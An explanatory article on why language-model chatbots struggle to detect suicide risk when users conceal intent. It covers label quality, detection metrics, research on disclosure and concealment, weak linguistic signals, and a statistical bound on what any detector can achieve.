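# Limits of language model suicide risk detection when users conceal intent

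## What suicide risk detection in chatbots tries to find

Suicide risk detection in chatbots automatically searches what people type to a program such as ChatGPT or Claude for signs that they may be thinking about suicide. Clinicians call such thoughts suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. These programs are general assistants, not purpose-built mental health services, but people in distress confide in them anyway. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Detection is also becoming a legal duty. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) describe a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based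 methods and direct anyone who voices it to a crisis service.

The phrase "risk detection" covers two tasks. Detection in the strict sense means recognising that a conversation shows current suicidal thoughts or intent. Prediction means estimating whether a person will attempt or die by suicide within a stated period. Checking a detection requires evidence of what the person was thinking at the time, while checking a prediction requires following up to learn what they did. Much of the research on text has neither kind of evidence and relies on readers' judgements of what was written.

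### Five targets, from a text to a death

Suicidal content is the easiest thing to find. A text has it if it is about suicide, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason, so a novelist's scene, a nursing student's essay and a mother's worry about her son all count. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a program on its conversations that flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible ideation. That is sensible if a flag only brings up a helpline banner, but a flag like this is weak evidence about the writer's own risk. Krishnan and colleagues write that the harmfulness of a text and the danger its author is in are "not interchangeable constructs", even though researchers call both "suicide content detection".

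Current ideation means that the person writing is having suicidal thoughts now. Many clinicians structure their assessments with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which grades ideation in five steps. *Instruments to assess suicide risk* lists them: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. The last two steps form a separate detection target, called "plan or intent", because they call for a faster response. The scale records suicidal behaviour in a separate section.

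*About Suicide Prevention*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines a suicide attempt as an act of self-harm with any intent to die that the person survives, and suicide as a death from such an act. Both are events, and when a program reads a message, the attempt or death that matters has not happened yet and may never happen.

The groups shrink quickly along this sequence. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the national survey on drug use and mental health, estimated that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. The CDC counted 48,824 suicide deaths at all ages in 2024, a year in which 14.3 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide. If a detector had flagged all of those adults and nobody else, its flags would have been wrong as forecasts of death within the year about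 290 times for each time they were right, even if everyone who died had been in the group.

Attempts are less rare, but it is still hard to predict who will move from suicidal thoughts to action. Chan, Wodchis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone*, cite a systematic review that put the share of people with ideation who go on to an attempt between 2.6% and 37%. In their own study of 14,708 survey respondents in Ontario, 302 reported ideation alone in the past year and 76 reported ideation with a plan or an attempt. Much the same characteristics (being young, poor or unpartnered, or having a mood or anxiety disorder) distinguished the first group from people without ideation and the second group from the first. This is closer to a continuum than "ideation-to-action" models propose. Those models hold that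 the factors that lead people to think about suicide differ from those that lead them to act, in which case a better detector of ideation would add little to a forecast of attempts. The study's findings give the detection of ideation some bearing on action, but the survey covered only one point in time and the group of 76 mixes plans with attempts. Chan and colleagues also call ideation a significant predictor that does not discriminate well.

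### What the labels record

A classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) learns from examples that people have labelled, and researchers test it against more labels of the same kind. The classifier can be no better than these labels, which in this field are mostly readers' impressions.

*Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* describes a widely used collection of Reddit posts in which the highest rating records a reader's belief that the poster is very likely to attempt suicide soon. That belief may be reasonable and still wrong. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* states that its system can claim to predict only ideation, because it is not known what happened to the people who wrote the posts. For Krishnan and colleagues, a psychiatrist sorted 516 Reddit posts into four levels. Indicator covers posts with no clear sign of personal risk, Ideation covers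 passive thoughts or marked distress, Behavior covers active thoughts with signs of movement towards acting, and Attempt covers a past or imminent attempt or an acute crisis. The psychiatrist worked from single posts, with no interview, history or outcomes, and the paper says its results support no inference about what happened to any author.

The names of the levels can mislead. *RSD-15K* (2025), another Reddit dataset, labels a post "Attempt" if it mentions a previous attempt, whether or not the writer has suicidal thoughts now. A model that does well on this category has learned to recognise posts about past attempts. That is useful because past attempts are among the strongest known risk factors, but it is a different skill from predicting a future one.

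The lowest risk level causes more trouble when users conceal intent. *RSD-15K* labels a post as no risk if its author denies suicidal intent. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) puts a post in its lowest class if it contains no explicit expression about suicide. Both rules are reasonable for sorting posts, because a reader has only the text to go on. But a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat a denial as a sign of safety, and a test that uses the same labels will count the classifier as correct whenever it rates a false denial as no risk.

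### From the user's words to a response

The path from a message to some kind of help usually runs through the same few stages, though not every product has them all.

Suicide risk detection in chatbots starts with the user's words, and every later step depends on them. A system may also keep information from earlier exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after signs of distress, so the company keeps short notes on earlier warning signs for a limited time.

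The language model then interprets the message itself before writing the chatbot's reply. Its developers train it to detect distress, but this does not necessarily produce a score that anyone can inspect. The model's interpretation shows only in the reply, for instance when the chatbot asks how the user is doing or suggests a crisis line.

Many companies run a safety classifier, a separate and often smaller model that scores a chatbot's messages or whole conversations for risk. The system acts only when a score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. Krishnan and colleagues set thresholds by hand at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to sort self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service, a filter for content that breaks a platform's rules, into their four levels. They found that the scores of neighbouring levels overlapped too much for any fixed threshold to separate them cleanly. A second version,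 which combined three scores, put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts into the more severe Attempt level. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that some content had also slipped past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds.

After a system flags a conversation, a human may review it, but often no one does. Anthropic says that a flag on Claude leads directly to a banner with sources of help. ChatGPT has a longer process for adults who have named a friend or relative as a contact in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an automated system flags the concern and tells the user that the contact may be notified. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, before the contact gets a brief message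 that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that even a reviewed message may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

The last stage is the response, usually supportive language and a crisis line, such as Samaritans in the United Kingdom or 988 in the United States and Canada, which people can call or text at any hour. Less often, the system alerts another person.

When human reviewers see only the cases that an automated classifier flags, they can dismiss false alarms but cannot find the people it missed. A person who conceals their intent from the classifier will therefore usually go undetected at the later stages too.

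### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 1,000 conversations, and the user is thinking about suicide in 10 of them.

| | True cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 950 of 990, or about 96%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 48, or one in six. The 40 wrong flags are false alarms, and the 2 unflagged cases are misses. Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". Accuracy, the share of all conversations classified correctly, is a poor guide when cases are this rare, because a program that never flagged anybody would score 99%, compared with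 about 96% for this classifier.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 9 of the 10 cases but raise 141 false alarms, so only 9 of 150 flags (6%) would be correct. OpenAI made the same point about its own measurements: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single figure that does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 1,000 conversations contain 9,900 pairs of a true case and a non-case (10 × 990), and an AUC of 0.9 means that the true case scores higher in 8,910 of them. The AUC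 measures only ranking, not how many flags will be false alarms at the threshold a company picks, and *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows that curves of quite different shapes can enclose the same area.

All of these measures depend on knowing which conversations are true cases. Suppose readers assigned the labels, and 6 of the 950 people in the "not flagged, not a case" cell were thinking about suicide but hid it from the readers as well as the classifier. There would then be 16 true cases instead of 10. The classifier found 8 of them, so its real sensitivity would be 50%, while the published figure would still be 80%.

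### Open disclosure, indirect expression and concealment

The gap between the measured figure and the real one depends on how openly people write. The simplest case is disclosure, in which the user tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in words such as "I have been thinking about suicide." Such a statement makes the subject explicit, though it may still be unclear how serious or immediate the danger is.

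Indirect expression hints at suicidal thoughts without stating them, whether or not the person means to hide anything. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point to two themes from the psychology of suicide, feeling like a burden on others and feeling that one doesn't belong. "Everyone would get on fine without me" might express either, or it might come from someone who has just trained their replacement at work. With indirect expression, the text contains evidence, but that evidence is hard to weigh.

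People who conceal suicidal thoughts deliberately hide them through silence, denial, understatement or a false reason for a question. When a chatbot asks about their mood, a user hiding suicidal thoughts may answer "I'm all right, it's been a long week", and another user may give the same answer truthfully. A classifier that sees only this message must give both users the same score. The rest of the conversation may or may not contain evidence that distinguishes them.

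These describe what a person does on one occasion, with one listener. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a woman who had told the chatbot about thoughts she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Others may confide in people but hide such thoughts from a chatbot, or speak openly one evening and deny everything the next. Risk also changes, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can approach a crisis and draw back from it within a single conversation.

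A clinician who doubts a patient's denial can look for other evidence. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Companies do receive some outside information, and Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns that come from user reports or third parties. In an ordinary conversation, though, the user's messages are nearly all the evidence available. The central question about this technology is how well it can detect suicide risk when most of the evidence comes from someone who may wish to hide their intent.

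## How often people hide suicidal thoughts, and why

*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis by David Hallford and colleagues, pooled the results of 94 studies with 1,044,629 participants and found that 45.9% of people who had thought about suicide, planned it or attempted it had told someone. In *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone* (2023), an article for general readers, Hallford gave a lower disclosure rate of 38% for thoughts or behaviour in the past month. He added that close to 60% of people who had died by suicide left no documented evidence of telling anyone.

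The past-month disclosure rate is the most relevant to chatbots, which have to detect current suicidal thoughts. It is also likely to be low, because someone whose thoughts began last week has had little time to tell anyone.

The studies behind these averages had very different results. The meta-analysis's prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, is 12.3% to 81.8%. Removing outliers narrowed the interval to between 35.8% and 55.7% and hardly changed the average, but left only 33 of the 94 studies. If almost two-thirds of the studies count as outliers, the average is a poor guide to any particular group of people.

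### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how often people hide suicidal thoughts depend heavily on whom researchers ask, how far back they look and what they accept as evidence. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) used a health survey from one region of the Netherlands. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in five US states. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a CDC report on deaths in 2023, uses records from coroners, medical examiners and police.

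Two Swedish teams read the medical records of people who died by suicide in 2015. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* (Hansson, Johnsson and colleagues, 2024) covered everyone under 25. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* (Sellin, Waern and colleagues, 2025) covered patients of all ages who had seen a specialist about a physical illness.

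| Study | People | What counted as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 1,074 US adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts | Ever telling anyone | 76% |
| Mérelle and colleagues | 719 Dutch adults with suicidal thoughts in the past year | Discussing the thoughts with anyone | 52% |
| Hansson and colleagues | 114 people under 25 who died by suicide | A note of death wishes, suicidal thoughts or plans in health records | About a third |
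| Sellin and colleagues | 468 people who died by suicide after specialist physical care | Any note of suicidal thoughts, plans, attempts or raised risk in that specialist's records | 24% |
| *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* | 38,329 people who died by suicide in the US | Evidence in official files that the person had disclosed intent | 21% |

Rodriguez and colleagues found the highest rate of disclosure, but they also asked the broadest question. They covered a whole lifetime and a long list of possible confidants, so telling a friend once, twenty years ago, counted. Clinical samples can also give high rates. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) studied 100 adolescents in an American crisis unit and found that 75% of those with suicidal thoughts had told someone, perhaps because young people often reach such a unit after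 somebody finds out. The Dutch result is more typical of the general population. ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, gives a similar estimate for Australia, where it says 39% of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody.

People who disclose suicidal thoughts may not tell someone who can help. In the American survey, about a quarter of those who had ever had suicidal thoughts (282 people) had told a mental health professional. Most had told a partner, relative or friend.

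Surveys also depend on people being honest about thoughts they may be hiding. In the Dutch survey, 719 people said they had suicidal thoughts and 298 declined to answer the question. Some of the 298 presumably had them too, and anyone who hid such thoughts by answering "no" was counted as not having them. The true share of people who tell nobody is probably higher than surveys suggest.

Files on people who have died avoid that problem, but coroners and police learn of a disclosure only if a witness or a document reveals it. *Intent disclosure in late-life suicide*, which uses the same American reporting system, explains that the system looks for disclosures within about a month of the death and counts cases with unknown status as non-disclosure. The 21% is therefore a minimum. Investigators found that 428 people had told a health worker and 378 had disclosed their intent through social media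 or other electronic means, each about 1% of the deaths with known circumstances. The electronic category does not list chatbots separately, and investigators may never have seen the private messages of many who died.

A patient file that doesn't mention suicidal thoughts is weak evidence that the patient concealed them. In the Swedish records, 168 of the 468 patients with physical illnesses saw a specialist doctor in their last month of life, and the doctor recorded an assessment of mental state and suicide risk for only 29 of them. The other 139 files contain no sign that anyone asked about suicidal thoughts, so we can't tell whether those patients would have denied them. In the other Swedish review, more than half of the young people had a health care visit in their final month, but the records mention suicidal plans in only 13% of cases.

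The evidence conflicts on whether people at greatest risk stay silent more often. In the Dutch survey, each step up a scale of how often people had suicidal thoughts roughly halved the odds that they had told nobody, and severely distressed people were also less likely to have kept quiet. In the American survey, people who had attempted suicide had nearly twice the odds of having told someone. But the meta-analysis found lower disclosure among people who died by suicide than in community samples. This may reflect gaps in the files, or people who are set on dying may have more reason to keep their thoughts to themselves.

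Some groups are also less likely than others to disclose suicidal thoughts. In the American survey, Black participants' odds of having told anyone were about a quarter of White participants' odds, after adjustment for other characteristics. If people show the same pattern with chatbots, a detector that depends on open statements will miss a larger share of people in some groups than in others.

### The origin of the 78% figure

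Clinicians often repeat that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts beforehand. The figure comes from *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003), which used 76 hospital charts from across the United States. The patients had died by suicide in hospital or soon after discharge, or had been left in a vegetative state by an attempt. Only 50 of the charts recorded what the patient had last communicated about suicidal thoughts, and 39 of those 50 patients (78%) had denied them. The paper's abstract lists the figure among percentages of all 76 patients without giving its denominator, which may be why few people quote it correctly. Across all 76, the share of denials would be 51% if the other 26 patients had all admitted to suicidal thoughts, and 86% if they had all denied them.

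The sample has other limits. The patients were all in psychiatric hospital or had just left, and 30 of the 76 were admitted because of suicidal thoughts, which means many had disclosed such thoughts at some point. Some denials may have been true when the patient made them, since the charts show symptoms easing and returning within days. The study also had no comparison group of inpatients who survived. Most of those inpatients may also have denied suicidal thoughts, in which case a denial would do little to distinguish them from the patients who died.

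The charts do support the paper's conclusion that denial alone "is not a reliable basis for a suicide risk determination". Twenty-one of the patients had a current agreement with staff not to harm themselves. Berman's later review of records, *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, also supports this conclusion. Of 157 patients who died by suicide, two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. The recorded diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances of patients who denied suicidal thoughts were much like those of patients who reported them.

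Hospital staff could at least observe how patients behaved, even when patients denied suicidal thoughts. Busch and colleagues found signs of severe anxiety or agitation during patients' last week in 79% of the charts they reviewed. The notes describe patients pacing and wringing their hands.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Hallford lists several reasons people hide suicidal thoughts. They may feel ashamed, fear rejection, worry about burdening others, doubt that anything can be done, or fear hospitalization or unwanted treatment. Some avoid the subject as a way of coping. A writer on Speaking of Suicide (2025) recalls keeping silent so that her parents would not blame themselves if she died, and adds that some people do not want anyone to stop them.

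In studies reviewed by Brausch and colleagues, adolescents feared that a professional would tell their parents, or that others would accuse them of seeking attention. But Brausch and colleagues also cite research on adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt, 62.5% of whom had tried to talk to their parents about their feelings beforehand and felt unheard. Hansson and colleagues mention interviews with people who survived an attempt, some of whom had chosen to say nothing while others had felt unable to share what was going on inside them. So some people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts aren't deliberately hiding them, although a detector lacks the same evidence in both cases.

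Fear of the consequences has some basis. Psychiatric News (2018) reports on 128 people who survived serious self-inflicted injuries, 29% of whom denied that they had attempted suicide. The odds of going home rather than to inpatient care were more than 10 times as high for patients who denied an attempt as for those who acknowledged one. Psychiatric staff noted suspicious circumstances in only 16 of the denials, and some of the other patients may have been telling the truth. Still, a patient who wants to go home has a reason to deny an attempt.

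These motives matter for chatbot design. If shame keeps someone quiet, a listener who cannot be shocked may help. If someone fears a visit from the police, a kinder tone will change little unless they believe the police won't come.

### What happens when an honest answer triggers a call

The most direct evidence on this fear comes from *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025). Ecological momentary assessment means asking people to report their thoughts and feelings repeatedly during daily life. Knorr and Ammerman sent smartphone surveys three times a day for 30 days to adults who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. Each survey asked participants to rate four statements about suicidal thoughts from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

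The study had a two-level safety procedure. If a participant rated any of the four statements 2 or higher, the app showed a reminder of crisis services. If they rated any of the statements about active suicidal thoughts 3 or higher, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. On the call, the researcher assessed the risk and, if necessary, drew up a safety plan with the participant. If someone was in acute danger and refused to seek help, the researcher was to ask the emergency services to check on them. Participants learned about this procedure before they agreed to take part.

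Of the 94 people who completed a survey at the end of the month, 81 remembered having suicidal thoughts while answering. Forty-eight of the 81 (59%) said they had understated or denied those thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Thirty-seven people had given a lower rating than was accurate, and 31 had reported no suicidal thoughts when they had some.

The end-of-month survey asked everyone who had considered hiding their thoughts for their reasons. Of the 49 people who had considered denying them altogether, 39 did not want a call from the research team, 27 feared a visit from the police or other emergency services, and 16 feared being forced into hospital. The answers were similar among people who had considered giving a lower rating. A few mentioned guilt, embarrassment or the feeling of being a burden, and a few did not believe they were in danger.

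Their fears went well beyond what happened. The team completed 78 calls with 33 participants, and none led to police involvement or a hospital stay. The researchers had also explained beforehand that survey answers alone would not trigger an emergency response. Knorr and Ammerman were somewhat surprised that people remained so worried after such a detailed explanation.

In this sample, people who hid or understated their suicidal thoughts were younger on average than the others (31, compared with 38) and more likely to have a job, but they were about as likely to have attempted suicide in the past (about 58% of each group).

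Three months later the researchers asked what would have made it easier to be honest, and 43 people gave usable answers. Just over half said they would feel fully comfortable only if some part of the safety procedure were removed, most often the compulsory call. Six wanted more detail about how the procedure worked, and others suggested a shorter conversation or a text message. One person said the reminder about the 988 crisis line discouraged honest answers because of bad experiences with such services. But seven said that knowing help was available encouraged them to report accurately, and three liked knowing that the team would check in.

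The study is small, and it relies on people later admitting that they had not been truthful, so the real share may be higher. It had no comparison group that answered the same questions without the prospect of a call, so it cannot show how much of the concealment the calls caused. The participants' own reasons suggest that the calls caused a good deal of it.

This creates a feedback problem for any system that acts on what people disclose, because lowering the threshold for action can make their reports less accurate. Suppose that 100 participants have thoughts strong enough for a rating of 3, and 30 of them enter a 2 to avoid a phone call. The team calls the other 70 and records these 30 as having mild thoughts. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the 30 if they kept answering the same way. But once they learn of the new rule, they have a reason to enter a 1, and so do people with milder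 thoughts who had been answering honestly.

The threshold at which researchers intervene may affect how often participants hide suicidal thoughts. Knorr and Ammerman cite an earlier study by Bentley and colleagues in which researchers intervened only when participants rated their intent at least 8 out of 10, and 22% of participants had understated their intent. Knorr and Ammerman think their own much lower threshold probably contributed to the difference between the two studies' results. The comparison is loose, because Bentley and colleagues asked about intent, while Knorr and Ammerman asked about suicidal thoughts in general.

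The feedback also makes it harder to tell whether the calls help. After an unusually high rating, participants who had spoken to a researcher scored 0.27 points lower (on a scale from 4 to 20) on the next survey than those who had not. Part of that small difference could be relief, but some participants could also have lowered their ratings to avoid another call.

Chatbot users can't see a numerical threshold, but when they write certain things they may see a crisis banner, a change in the tone of the replies, or a notice that their trusted contact may be told. Some users probably change what they write in response. We don't know how many do, or how many find the same signals reassuring.

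### Telling a computer instead of a person

Others have long argued that people are more open with a machine. *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire* (Levine, Ancil and Roberts, 1989) reported on 102 patients in hospital after deliberate self-harm, who each answered questions on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. A review of such tools, *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*, cites the study as evidence that patients will confide things to a computer that they might not tell the clinician.

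Patients may have been franker with the computer, but the study design allows other explanations. Everyone did the computer interview first, and the computer asked every patient a fixed set of questions and scored the answers the same way. The researchers also found that a patient's personality influenced how the psychiatrist judged their symptoms. Even if patients were equally frank in both interviews, the computer may have done better partly because it scored them more consistently.

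Patients' preferences are clearer. In *Responses of Parasuicides to a Computerized Interview*, Petrie and Abell (1994) asked 150 people in hospital after self-harm which kind of interview they preferred. About 52% chose the computer and 17% a doctor. This preference was stronger among patients with more suicidal thoughts, more hopelessness and lower self-esteem, whose disclosures matter most for detection. Other patients seem to care less. *The Computer as Clinician Assistant* reports that many people feel less embarrassed when a computer asks about suicidal thoughts, but most have no overall preference between a computer and a clinician.

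These results conflict less with Knorr and Ammerman's than they first appear to. Knorr and Ammerman's participants also typed their answers into a phone, and more than half still hid or understated something, because a person might call them afterwards. The patients in the older studies were already in hospital and the staff knew why, so they probably had less to lose by answering honestly. Answering on a screen may reduce embarrassment without reducing the fear of what happens next. Testing this would require varying the listener and the consequences separately, which none of these experiments did.

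Recent surveys suggest that some people tell chatbots things they would not tell others. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) published comments from such people, one of whom found it easier to ask questions "without feeling judged". The comments are a selection and cannot show how common this is. A nationally representative American survey by McBain and colleagues, summarised in Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026), found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and 63.3% of these users had not discussed this use with anyone. Some of them may show signs of trouble only in their chatbot conversations. But the survey covered mental health advice in general, and people who do not discuss their chatbot use are not necessarily hiding suicidal thoughts.

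Neither survey gives the share of users with suicidal thoughts who hide them from the chatbot. Companies' figures can't supply it either, because they include only people who bring up suicide. On ChatGPT, over a million people do so each week, according to a headline quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025).

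## What a model can infer when intent is hidden

When someone hides suicidal thoughts from a chatbot, the model can infer risk only from indirect signs. These might include a habit of wording, a theme such as being a burden, a change from how the person wrote last month, a recent loss, or a request that would be harmless from most people. Each sign helps only if people at risk show it more often than everyone else does. The research is also limited because its cases come mostly from people who disclosed suicidal thoughts somewhere, and they may write differently from people who never tell anyone.

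### Signs without a statement

Psychologists have long linked distress to certain kinds of words, especially "I", "me" and "my". In *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues (2025) studied the posts of 992 Reddit users who said they had borderline personality disorder, a condition in which suicidal thoughts are common. They excluded the 1,968 posts that coders had marked as mentioning suicidality or self-injury and measured the wording of the rest. Users who had disclosed recent suicidality more often also used more "I" words, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16. It was 0.14 for negative emotion words and 0.11 for absolute words such as "always" and "never". *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found correlations with suicidality of 0.11 for "I" words and 0.18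 for negations in a sample of 6,962 from a chat counselling service for young people.

Counting "I" words does little to identify which individuals are at risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two groups are the same size, one at risk and one not, and the correlation between being at risk and using "I" words is 0.16. If usage in each group follows a bell curve, a cut-off that caught 63% of the people at risk would also flag half of the others.

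This weak pattern does not hold in every study. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, a review of smartphone research, reports that in some analyses self-focused language did not reliably distinguish states of risk. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression among Korean speakers, perhaps because they often leave pronouns out.

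Themes carry more meaning than single words. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sorted 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, by loneliness, lack of reciprocal love, self-hate and the sense of being a liability to others. These categories correspond to the themes of burden and not belonging that Saltz and Leibowicz point to. But everyone in the sample was posting on a suicide forum, so the results don't show how common the same themes are elsewhere. The team's starting phrases for these categories include low self-esteem, shame, living alone and distress from unemployment, which also describe many people who are not suicidal.

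A second Reddit study by an overlapping team does have a comparison group. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared people who later posted on r/SuicideWatch with people who had never posted in any mental health forum. Mental health and life struggles made up 15.5% of the topics in the r/SuicideWatch group's earlier posts and 13.7% in the comparison group's. Words about death made up 1.8% and 1.6%, respectively.

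Comparing a person's language with their own past language avoids some of this overlap. Entwistle and colleagues followed users through the weeks around 159 disclosures of recent suicidality. Anxiety words rose two weeks before a disclosure, and sadness words and swearing rose in the week before. But swearing rose again two weeks after the disclosure and anxiety words three weeks after, so a detector based on these rises would have reacted then too. *In their own words* examined about 21,000 phone entries from each of five adolescents hospitalized in a suicidal crisis. Suicide-related language and negative sentiment increased in the last ten days before admission for four of the five, but both also appeared outside periods of acute risk. Neither analysis shows how often the same rises occur in people who are never in danger.

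The evidence on recent losses is weaker. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) list life stress among the factors linked to suicide across populations, but add that these factors are often too imprecise about timing to anticipate behaviour within hours, days or weeks. Most people who lose a parent, a partner or a job do not become suicidal. A user's mention of such a loss is a reason for a chatbot to pay closer attention, but little basis for flagging the user as at risk.

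The hardest signs to interpret are requests whose meaning depends on who is asking. A question about the dangers of a common household product may come from a person at risk, a nurse, a novelist or a parent trying to make the house safe. Bloom and colleagues found that teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour typed language about lethal means more often than those without one. But how much weight a system should give such a question depends on what share of the people who ask it are at risk, which can't be inferred from the words alone.

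The same study shows that even open references to suicide can mislead. In one group of high-risk teenagers, research staff read all 8,247 phone entries flagged by a list of suicide-related terms and judged that only 4,399 were about suicide. An estimated 14.5% of those seriously expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Another 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as a remark about missing a bus, and teenagers with no suicidal history made such jokes about as often as the others. Clinicians who read the serious entries found it hard to recognise true intent without more context.

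### The limit on separating concealers from others

Some of these difficulties come from weak models and small studies, but one would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose a detector is used on conversations from two groups, people who conceal suicidal thoughts and people who are not at risk. If every kind of conversation is equally common in both groups, any rule will flag the same share of each, so the detector will do no better than chance.

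If the two piles differ, the size of the difference limits what a detector can achieve. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance. Take any set of texts and compare the share of concealers' writing that falls into it with the share of other people's writing that does. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set of texts can produce, from 0 if the two groups write alike to 1 if their writing never overlaps. The conversations that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its sensitivity on concealers and its false alarm rate (the share of people not at risk whom it flags) cannot be larger than that:

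sensitivity on concealers ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for telling AI-written text from human text. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) applies the same reasoning to attackers who try to guess whether a record was in a model's training data. Neither paper is about suicide, but the argument holds for any two sources of text.

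In the example of the "I" words, the total variation distance is about 0.13. A detector that relied on that sign alone and flagged 1% of people not at risk could catch at most 14% of those at risk. Combining many signs increases the distance, but it is unknown by how much for real people who conceal intent. These people also differ from one another. If 70% of them wrote exactly like people not at risk, and the other 30% always revealed something that people not at risk would never write, the distance would be 0.3, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 31% of them.

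How well a model can detect suicide risk also depends on whom we count as not at risk. People in despair are easy to tell apart from people asking for recipes, but much harder to tell apart from people who are grieving, exhausted or depressed without being suicidal. A chatbot's safety classifier has to deal with those users too, so a test that uses cheerful people as its comparison group will overstate what a detector can do.

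Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best possible detector, which compares how likely each text is under one source with how likely it is under the other, exactly reaches the limit on detection. Real models fall short of that limit, so a more capable model still helps, because it may detect combinations of signs that a weaker one misses. Raising the limit itself requires more evidence about the person.

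More text can supply that evidence. If each sample is independent and the two sources differ at all, the distance grows towards 1 as samples accumulate, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection then becomes possible. Halving the initial distance roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. This is promising for identifying a bot account with thousands of posts, but less so for a person who conceals their thoughts, because their messages are not independent. Someone who has decided to seem fine will probably seem fine in the tenth message for the same reason as in the first. If their writing contains no trace of what they conceal, the distance stays at zero no matter how much they write.

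### What concealment does to overall sensitivity

A detector's overall sensitivity is an average over people who disclose and people who conceal:

overall sensitivity = (share who disclose × sensitivity on them) + (share who conceal × sensitivity on them)

Suppose half of users with suicidal thoughts disclose them, which is near the average in Hallford's meta-analysis. If a detector catches 95% of those who disclose and 20% of those who conceal, its overall sensitivity is (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 57.5%. If it were tested only on open statements, its measured sensitivity would be 95%.

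Better recognition of open statements can improve this result only slightly. Catching every person who discloses would raise overall sensitivity from 57.5% to 60%, while doubling sensitivity among those who conceal to 40% would raise it to 67.5%. Overall sensitivity also depends on the share of people who conceal. If the detector's responses frightened some users into silence and that share rose from 50% to 60%, overall sensitivity would fall to 50% with no change in the software.

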